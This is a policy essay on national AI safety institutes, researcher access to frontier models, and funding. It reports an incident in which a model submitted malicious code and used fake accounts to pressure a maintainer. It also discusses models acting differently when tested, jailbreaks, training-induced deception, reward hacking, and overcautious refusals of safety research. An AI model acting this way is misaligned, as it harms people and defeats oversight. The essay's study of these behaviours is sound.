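More important changes took place between the two renamings, without a new mandate. The centre's new leader, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lost his job in April 2026 after four days. That August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, also asked Lutnick in a letter why the centre had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The research may have continued, but assessing foreign models was one of the centre's written tasks, so a mandate is evidently a poor guide to what the public will get to see.

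### Languages, local harms and shared tests

Several Asian governments have asked different questions from those asked by the British and American governments. Japan's institute published a guide to evaluation in September 2024 that covers fairness, privacy and explainability as well as security. Late that year, Singapore organised a contest in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get four language models to produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages. A model that behaves well in English may still insult or mislead someone who writes in Malay, and an American company may be slow to notice.

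South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics and telecommunications laboratory. A law that took effect in January 2026 allows the science minister to run such an institute and lists its tasks. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that works through universities and other partners. The first projects in India's national programme for safe and trusted AI included work on reducing bias, auditing algorithms and making models forget specific data. Little of this is alignment research in the strict sense, although a model's failure to follow its developer's intentions in Korean or Hindi is an alignment failure.

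France gave each subject within INESIA to a body that already worked on it. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, LNE measures performance, Inria does research, and PEReN, a government data-science unit, supports regulators. France therefore doesn't need to build a new laboratory, and one minister would find it harder to redirect all the work at once. But alignment does not obviously belong to any of the four bodies, so they could easily all neglect it.

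The institutes compare their methods through the international network. In its first joint test, in November 2024, British, American and Singaporean researchers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in procedure could change the results. The next exercise, which Singapore helped to lead, tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and people needed to check the work of the language model that graded the answers. A third exercise in 2025 tested whether AI agents would leak private data or help with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks.

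These tests dealt mostly with misuse and reliability. They also show why the network could drop "Safety" from its name in December 2025 and keep working. Governments that disagree about which AI risks matter can still agree on how to translate a prompt or count a refusal. The drawback is that the network has less reason to say which risks deserve attention first.

Singapore has also sought agreement on priorities. It convened the meeting behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries. A companion report on the risks of AI agents relies on advice from frontier developers, and its organisers say it meets a pressing industry need. The developers' involvement makes the advice practical, but it also gives companies a say in a government's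 account of what researchers should study.

### African proposals

African governments have had much less influence on these agendas. Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. No country on the continent had a dedicated safety institute. They proposed an African AI Safety Institute, public education, an annual forum under the African Union, a policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable people first, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

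Their reasons come from local experience. In Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions. AI-generated hate speech did similar damage in Ethiopia during the Tigray war. Tests written in California would probably cover neither case well.

Some of the harms on their list come from governments. Activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear that the authorities will use facial recognition against their opponents, and Ugandan police have said that such cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. An institute inside an interior ministry would find it hard to investigate such uses. A regional body under the African Union would be more independent of any one government, though its members would still control its budget.

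### The public interest and the minister of the day

Supporters of public laboratories say the laboratories can choose questions for the public's benefit because they have nothing to sell. A sceptic would answer that they choose whatever suits the current minister. One way to test these claims is to look at which research questions stayed the same when the politicians in charge changed.

The core of the work has been stable. Since 2023 Britain has changed its governing party and reorganised AISI's parent department, but AISI still studies cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The American centre has tested models for national security risks under both President Biden and President Trump. In both countries these risks are serious and uncontroversial enough for work on them to continue under a new government.

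Subjects on which the parties disagree have fared worse. Britain dropped bias and the United States dropped individual rights within four months of each other, and neither government cited evidence that those harms had become less serious. The British case does not quite fit the sceptic's account, because the minister stayed the same. Kyle had overseen the institute under its old name for seven months before he changed its remit as the political climate shifted.

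Other safety researchers are unlikely to fill that gap. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified mentioned race. The work will fall mainly to ethics researchers, who belong to a separate community and have no comparable government institute.

Alignment is a stable part of the core work in Britain but has never had a secure place in the American mandate. The difference is partly due to the people involved. Irving brought a research programme with him when he joined AISI, whereas CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. A public laboratory may therefore do alignment research mostly because someone there wants to, much as Anthropic's founders wanted to do interpretability.

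Legislation could make public research agendas more stable. In June 2026, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would put the American centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary could not then use a press release to rewrite tasks set by statute, although Congress could still write a narrow mandate.

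The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, has proposed a National AI Laboratory that the Commerce Department would sponsor and fund. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* presents the lab as a way to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan. Tying the lab to the plan is a sensible way to win this administration's support, but the next administration may have a different plan.

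## Who gets to study the most capable models

Researchers can study some alignment questions with just a chatbot subscription, but for others they need a company to let them see or change parts of its model that it normally keeps private.

Researchers can have six levels of access to a model. At the first level, they see only the model's answers. The second level is access to its written reasoning, the third is access to versions without safeguards, and the fourth is fine-tuning, which means training the model further. The fifth is access to the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. The sixth is access to the training data and the checkpoints, copies of the model that the company saved at different stages of training.

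The question of whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested illustrates what each level adds. If the model does, good test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

### One question at six depths

Someone who can see only a model's answers can give it the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once disguised as real work. If the model behaves better when the signs are obvious, tests overstate how well it behaves. If it behaves the same both times, the result is ambiguous, because the model may be consistent or may have detected the disguised test.

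A model's written reasoning often includes its view of its situation, but that view can be unreliable. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) returns to the worst case from July, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and read the model's reasoning as it worked. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

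The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation. Reasoning may also become less useful over time. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

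Safeguards can hide the behaviour a tester wants to see. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has filters that block risky requests in fields such as cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser filters. If a filter stops a hacking exercise halfway through, the tester will not learn whether the model would have respected the limits set for it. AISI ran its July tests with the cybersecurity filters off, and Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

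Researchers can use fine-tuning to change what a model treats as a sign that it is being tested. For example, they could train a copy on invented documents stating that every test contains a certain phrase, then give it the same tasks with and without the phrase. If the copy misbehaved only when the phrase was missing, it would be behaving well because the phrase signaled a test. However, the extra training may change the model in other ways too.

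Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for internal signs that it has recognised a test, even when it doesn't mention one. Anthropic does this with its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company scores transcripts of its automated behaviour tests from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

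Cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. One way to find out would be to suppress the internal pattern and rerun the tests, which only someone who can change the model's activations can do.

Researchers with access to checkpoints and training data could find out when a model started to recognise tests and what in its training caused this. They could repeat the same experiment on successive checkpoints, then examine the data the model was being trained on when its behaviour changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on this kind of knowledge when it argues that the company's specific training processes were somewhat unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment without anyone knowing. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more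 common than Anthropic believes. Outsiders who can't see the training records have to take much of the argument on trust.

This question arose in October, when Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the July incident on the same day. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because their training had improved or because they had recognised the test. The models' answers and written reasoning alone are unlikely to settle that, since the models would behave well in the test under either explanation.

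### Where each institution stands

A frontier company has every kind of access to its own models, but mostly an ordinary customer's access to its rivals' models. The other institutions depend on the access the companies give them.

| Institution | Known access to closed frontier models | Before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Everything for their own models; mostly customer access to rivals' | Yes, for their own |
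| AISI | Answers, some models' written reasoning, some versions without safeguards | Often |
| US Commerce Department's testing centre | Early access; depth not public | Yes |
| METR | For Mythos 5.1: answers and written reasoning, plus information from the company | Yes |
| Universities | Mostly answers, through a restricted interface | Seldom |

According to Beaumont, AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It tells job applicants that they will have "priority access to top models". Its published alignment work on commercial models relies mainly on the models' actions and written output. This evidence was enough to discover that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for its attacks, but not to trace that behaviour to the model's training.

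The American centre may well see models earlier than anyone else outside the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the centre had made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, an executive order provided for the US government to preview certain models before any other partner. The technical threshold for which models qualify is classified. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that there is no public account of what this access involves. The administration finished a testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Public evidence therefore does not show whether the centre could run the deeper versions of the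 experiment.

METR's test of Mythos 5.1 shows how much access an independent institute can get. METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and could read its reasoning. But it based its conclusions mainly on information from Anthropic, namely scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. METR called the assessment preliminary. It covered the model's ability to do AI research and did not include a full study of its alignment.

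Universities usually have less access. Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies hold usage records, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to shape the models' behaviour, and the results of internal tests. Companies form partnerships with academics, but usually under tight restrictions. A university group can study evaluation awareness in a commercial model by varying the prompts, but it will struggle to find out whether the model also behaves differently with real customers.

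### What the voluntary agreements promise

Public laboratories in Britain and the United States get access to the most capable models mostly through memoranda of understanding, written statements of how two parties intend to cooperate. One of the most detailed that Britain's AISI has is with Google DeepMind. Under their research partnership, which began in late 2025, they share data and publish papers together. Their work covers the monitoring of models' written reasoning and AI's effects on emotions, relationships and the economy.

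AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere under broader agreements between those companies and the British government. Beaumont notes that each agreement includes a commitment to work with AISI.

Companies benefit from sharing their models with AISI for misuse testing because it can find weaknesses before criminals do. When AISI attacked the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic, it found dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that get round a model's refusals on a wide range of requests. Companies have less incentive to share models for alignment research, which may find a fault that they cannot quickly repair.

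A commitment to work together also leaves the company to decide which models to share, how early, and how much access to give. The British government has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but AISI received the full reasoning of only the Claude models, not GPT-5, for its sabotage tests. The agreement with Anthropic also did not stop the company from releasing a model that AISI had not tested.

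The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis for access. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let it request documents from developers and evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts. But RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the phrase. Even a laboratory with legal powers may therefore have to argue about whether "appropriate access" includes a model's activations or only its answers.

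### The request to keep new models from British testers

In autumn 2026 AISI learned how much its access also depended on the US government, which had already begun to control who could use American models, most forcefully through export restrictions in June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

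On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic wrote that the model was available only to some US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the company. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra the same week, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

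Anthropic released another model, Opus 5.5, on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

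The security argument has some merit, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start in repairing their own software. But that advantage is a better reason for giving the United States early access for a short period than for excluding an ally until an unspecified date.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called it a sign that the administration was softening its position on international AI safety work.

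It is not entirely clear who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, and that this prompted Anthropic's decision. Other reports describe a request and say only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it. Anthropic had been under American export restrictions in June, so a request may not have been very different from an order.

Either way, AISI now needs permission from both the company and the US government to test an American model early. A British law that required developers to share models would address only the company's permission. If the US government forbade the sharing, the company would have to choose which government to obey, and Britain could threaten little beyond the company's access to the British market. According to Butcher, the restored access also covers unreleased models from Google DeepMind, which has its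 headquarters in London but an American owner.

The testers' nationality mattered more for access than whether they worked for a government. METR, an American non-profit, had ten days with Mythos 5.1, while the UK's AISI had none. Being part of the government did help AISI afterwards, because a minister could argue its case in Washington, where a British university would have had a harder time getting a reply.

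The damage to alignment research was probably modest. The models of 22 September were already on sale, so AISI could use them as a customer, though with their safeguards on. It also published its investigation of the older Mythos 5 less than two weeks after the reversal. The request did much more damage to AISI's other job, warning ministers about a model before its release, because a late warning is useless. If such gaps became common, they would also hurt researchers who need to compare a long series of models.

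### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, give them privileges like those of employees, and let them examine models before release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation business.

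Embedding outsiders at a company could let them use activations and training records without the company sending copies anywhere. That matters because, as Irving told the Guardian in October, the companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Every outside laboratory that holds the weights gives thieves another target. An embedded evaluator could also, in principle, suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how it behaves.

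The promises have already caused disputes. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of tension over whether evaluators may publish their findings, and of limits on the information and time evaluators get. They fear that evaluation on the companies' terms will come to seem normal, and that evaluators will mostly answer the questions developers want answered. Several of these critics work for organisations with their own stake in how independent evaluation develops, but public evidence supports part of their complaint. METR had ten days with Mythos 5.1, which is very little time to assess a frontier model.

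Kalkar and colleagues also draw on earlier research, which found that developers had restricted outside evaluators' access to information about the models and their effects on society, and had set extremely short deadlines.

AISI's July test shows why time matters. The worst behaviour, the attack with fake accounts, occurred in one of 43 runs. If that was the model's true rate, an evaluator with time for only ten runs would have had a 21% chance of seeing it (1 − (42/43)¹⁰). The evaluator would probably have seen some unauthorised action, since nine of AISI's 43 runs contained one, but would most likely have underestimated how severe the model's behaviour could be.

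Limited depth of access causes a different problem. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers could test it a thousand times and still not know whether it behaved well because it had recognised the test. RUSI argues that more sophisticated models will require deeper access, and that nobody has yet agreed what counts as adequate. As models become harder to monitor, access that was enough for one may not be enough for the next.

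Some American states are trying to make outside evaluation depend less on developers' goodwill. An Illinois law from July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. A California law passed in September lets the state certify evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. A bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department has licensed.

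These laws would help auditors more than researchers. An auditor checks whether a model meets certain requirements, and Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the auditor examined. A researcher may need to trace an odd result to a part of the model that nobody planned to inspect. Embedded evaluators could therefore get deep access for only a few questions, while academics could still study any question but with only shallow access.

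### What open-weight models can replace

Open-weight models give everyone much of the access that companies restrict on their closed models. A doctoral student can download one, read its activations, fine-tune it and remove its refusals. To study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, the student could find the associated internal pattern, suppress it and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Other groups can repeat the work on the same model, and no government can recall copies already downloaded.

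The main disadvantage of open models is that they are less capable than the latest closed ones. The AI Security Institute estimated that they lag by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up.

A lag of a few months still matters when companies release models so quickly. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. If the estimated lag holds, outsiders could expect an open model with similar hacking skill between October 2026 and January 2027. By mid-November, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

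The estimate also measures hacking skill, and alignment problems may not follow the same timetable. Anthropic's score for evaluation awareness rose from 35% to 43% of transcripts between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, released just over two months apart. If awareness generally grows with ability, experiments on open models will tend to underestimate it in the strongest closed ones. But AISI found that models from several companies gave invalid reasons for harmful actions, much as Mythos 5 did. Failures that appear across companies are more likely to appear in open models too, where researchers can study them without anyone's permission.

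Open weights also don't give researchers the fullest access to a model. Most developers who publish a model's weights do not publish its training data or checkpoints. Olmo, the fully open model used to check Apollo's work on reward seekers, is an exception. Without those records, a researcher can show that a model recognises tests but can only guess which part of its training was responsible. Researchers also cannot learn from the weights how a company monitors its own model, or what the model does for millions of customers.

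Countries worried about American restrictions may turn to open models. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and some governments are paying to train models of their own. Alignment researchers who relied on Chinese open models would no longer risk the US government cutting off their access to a model they are studying, but they would still depend on Chinese companies to publish new models.

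## Staff, money, computing power and publicly trained models

A public laboratory that wants to study a strong model without anyone's permission has to train one itself or run a copy on its own machines. Both take researchers, chips and money, and AI companies have far more of all three.

Britain's AISI is among the best-funded national AI institutes. It lists funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, gets $10 million, which ABC News put at about an eighth of the British figure. According to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year. AISI's budget is about 0.7% of that, and CAISSI's is less than 0.1%.

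These percentages exaggerate the gap in alignment research, because a company spends most of its money on building, running and selling models. Companies rarely publish what they spend on alignment, and their pledges are unreliable evidence of it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, but it dissolved the team ten months later. Companies can also move resources quickly. In 2026 Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, a group larger than the entire research staff of many public laboratories.

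AISI's budget is due to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October. If that money covers three years, it adds £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, but that is the value of national machines shared with other British researchers, so it is a poor guide to how much computing AISI can do in a given week.

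### What government researchers earn

A March 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, gives a pay range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. At the top level, base pay is £68,770 and a "technical allowance" of £76,230 makes up the rest. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on base pay.

This pay is high for the British civil service but low for the field. The Star reported that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Much of the difference comes from shares. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026.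 Ignoring dilution, a $10,000 holding would have grown to more than $2 million.

The AI Security Institute competes for researchers, both junior and senior, by offering early access to frontier models, direct contact with the prime minister's office and freedom from pressure to release products. A small team can also influence a much larger company. The institute reports that after its alignment testers found that Claude models sometimes refused to help with harmless safety research, Anthropic began testing for the problem and fixed it in its next release.

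Staff on temporary appointments eventually leave, and charities now also compete to hire them. Resolution, which hired several of AISI's theorists, received a $160 million grant, 16 times CAISSI's annual budget.

### How many researchers $10 million supports

CAISSI's budget would pay for perhaps 20 researchers. The estimate depends on what each one costs and how much money is left after paying for computing, offices, security and administration.

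The middle band in AISI's advertisement is £105,000 to £115,000. On a salary of £110,000, the employer also pays about £16,000 in pension contributions and £16,000 in national insurance, the British payroll tax. The total is about £142,000, or $190,000. An American government researcher would probably cost more, so the estimate uses $250,000 including benefits. The last row of the table shows the case where the centre tries to match a company package of $2 million.

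| Yearly cost per researcher | If the whole $10 million pays for researchers | If half of it does |
|---|---|---|
| $190,000 (middle of AISI's range) | 53 | 26 |
| $250,000 (assumed American cost) | 40 | 20 |
| $2 million (assumed company package) | 5 | 2 |

AISI's accounts suggest a lower number. It has a little over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million, or roughly £660,000 for each of them. That figure is high because the budget also covers grants, computing and policy staff. At that rate, $10 million would support 11 technical staff. CAISSI could exceed that number if other agencies lend it experts and companies let it use their models for free.

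Twenty good researchers can learn a lot about one or two models, but CAISI has agreements with five large developers. It must also assess foreign systems and help write voluntary standards, so even a director who cared about alignment would struggle to spare staff for alignment research.

### CAISSI's directors and the bill in Congress

CAISI has not kept a director long enough to plan a research programme. Collin Burns lost the job within days in April 2026, and his replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the outset. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, NIST, became acting director. Officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director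 in November.

The centre may also lose some of its most experienced people. Reuters reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. That would be a heavy loss for a body of this size, even if they stayed in close touch with their former colleagues.

Congress could increase the centre's funding. The bill that the House science committee backed in June would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. Roll Call reports that he proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. If half the money went to researchers at $250,000 each, as assumed above, $20 million would pay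 for 40 researchers and $100 million for 200.

An authorisation doesn't provide money; Congress still has to appropriate it. The House has also been slow to act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### Credits from the companies

A laboratory that can't afford enough computing power may accept it as a gift. On 24 October 2026, for example, Britain announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will receive £100 million of public money, £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI, and up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support from Anthropic.

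The companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the laboratory's resources, valued at the companies' own prices. A credit usually costs the donor less than its face value, because the price of using a model includes more than the cost of running it. The laboratory also can't use credits to pay salaries or buy a rival's products.

Accepting a company's donated credits is probably a good arrangement for a biosecurity laboratory, which uses the models as tools to study disease. An alignment laboratory would be using the credits to investigate the company that donated them, and would depend on that company to renew them.

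The British government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists more than a dozen backers for the Alignment Project. With that many, the project could survive the loss of any one company, although losing a larger donor would noticeably reduce its funding.

Publicly owned computers give researchers more independence. A new safety centre in New York State will draw on more than 80 researchers, who will stay at their own institutions and use the shared supercomputers of Empire AI, a public-private initiative (Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026)). The House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which shares computing power and data with American academics. Obernolte worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only behind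 closed doors at large companies. Researchers can use these machines to study open models or train new ones, but the machines don't provide the weights of closed models.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is the most open large model from a public institution. Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the training code, checkpoints saved during training, and the means to reconstruct the training data, which gives outsiders the deepest of the six levels of access.

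A rough calculation shows how small the project was by industry standards. Training a model of this kind takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Two and a half years later, a national project with one of Europe's best public supercomputers used less than a third as many. That is also below the 10²⁵ threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

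In the team's own tests of general language understanding, the larger Apertus model did about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size that was then 14 months old. Apertus was further behind the best closed models, because Llama 3.1 70B had not been at the frontier when it was released. The leading Chinese open-weight models, which companies trained, were only a few months behind the best closed models. A researcher who wants a strong model and doesn't need its training records would be better off with one of those.

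Apertus is more useful for investigating where a behaviour comes from. Its developers used it to study memorisation, the tendency of models to repeat passages from their training data word for word. They left a small share of tokens out of the calculation used to update the model, so it was never trained to predict a whole passage in sequence. This sharply reduced verbatim copying and did little harm to the model's abilities. Alignment researchers could use the same records to trace an unwanted behaviour to its source.

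UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is also backing two university AI laboratories with up to £60 million, starting with about £8 million each. One of them, SOFAIR at University College London, aims to create a new generation of open-source models and reduce dependence on a few suppliers, according to Government Technology's *£60m for AI development at two new University labs*. Together the two laboratories will get less than AISI receives in a year, so they are unlikely to catch up with the frontier by doing what the companies do and would have to find a cheaper way to build a capable model.

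### Questions for small models

Some alignment experiments need many training runs, so a small model is the better choice for them even at a well-funded laboratory. With the computing power used to train the larger Apertus model, a team could train almost nine models of the smaller size, each on the same amount of text, and change one thing in each.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this sort in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed AI and how favorably. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models' choices worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models useful as assistants weakened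 the effect but did not remove it.

Nobody could have learned this by querying a finished model, because it required comparing several versions that differed only in their pretraining data. The effect may not be as strong in a model that costs hundreds of times more and goes through far more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and a company would have to check that.

Small models are a poor guide to failures that depend on skill. Mythos 5 could attack a software project through fake accounts because it was good at hacking and could pursue a plan over many steps. A model that loses track of its plan after ten steps will look harmless in the same test. AISI's sabotage evaluations also require a model that is a competent research assistant, because otherwise nobody can tell sabotage from ordinary mistakes.

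### Shanghai and the other Chinese centres

China's state-backed laboratories do more model training than Western government institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has released the open-weight model families InternLM, InternVL and Intern-S1. Intern-S1, a scientific model from July 2025, has about 241 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the larger Apertus model.

The laboratory built Intern-S1 from a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published. It added a component for images and trained the combination on another 5 trillion tokens, half of them scientific. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and it gives the laboratory a model closer to the frontier. But the laboratory's researchers know only what Alibaba has disclosed about the earlier training, so they can't trace every behaviour to its source.

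The laboratory has had ties to industry since it was founded. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, also founded the facial-recognition company SenseTime, which helped to develop the first InternLM model. Zhou Bowen, who now leads the laboratory, used to run AI research at the online retailer JD.com. So public money has not separated the laboratory from the companies, but it has given its researchers models to examine in detail.

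Publicly funded laboratories have used these resources for alignment research. *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), by Hu, Wang and colleagues at one such laboratory and Fudan University, investigated whether training a model on one kind of bad example makes it dishonest in general. Earlier work had shown that a model trained to write insecure code or give wrong medical advice can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

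The team first trained open-weight models on such flawed answers, then tested them in situations that gave them a reason to lie, such as a user pressing for a particular reply. The models became more dishonest, although the training had not been about lying. The team then mixed the bad examples into ordinary training data, as might happen by accident at a company. When they made up just 1% of the data, honest behaviour fell by more than 20%.

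In the last experiment, the researchers trained an assistant on its conversations with a simulated population of users, rather than on a deliberately harmful data set. Some of the users were biased and rewarded answers that suited them. When these users made up 10% of the population, the assistant became more dishonest.

The models were small and the users were simulated, so the percentages may not hold for a commercial chatbot. But the result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that reward hacking in faulty training environments can spread to other misconduct. The experiment didn't require any company's permission, and any group with a modest cluster of chips can repeat it.

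The laboratory also tests other developers' models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) looked at seven dangers, including cyberattacks, persuasion, deception and self-replication, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone. Most were in yellow for persuasion, and a few reasoning models were in yellow for deception or self-replication. The laboratory developed the underlying framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

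Other Chinese cities have their own centres. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry have backed since 2018, publishes language models and the software for building them. In Shenzhen, the Peng Cheng Laboratory provided the supercomputer on which researchers working with Huawei trained PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model, in 2021. State backing has drawbacks abroad. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the academy and has made it harder for it to buy American chips and work with Western laboratories.

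### The American national laboratories

The US Department of Energy has the computing power that CAISSI lacks. Three of its laboratories, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, run supercomputers that can each do more than 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported a commitment 500 times CAISSI's annual budget. That same week, the White House's science adviser faced questions about cuts to overall research funding.

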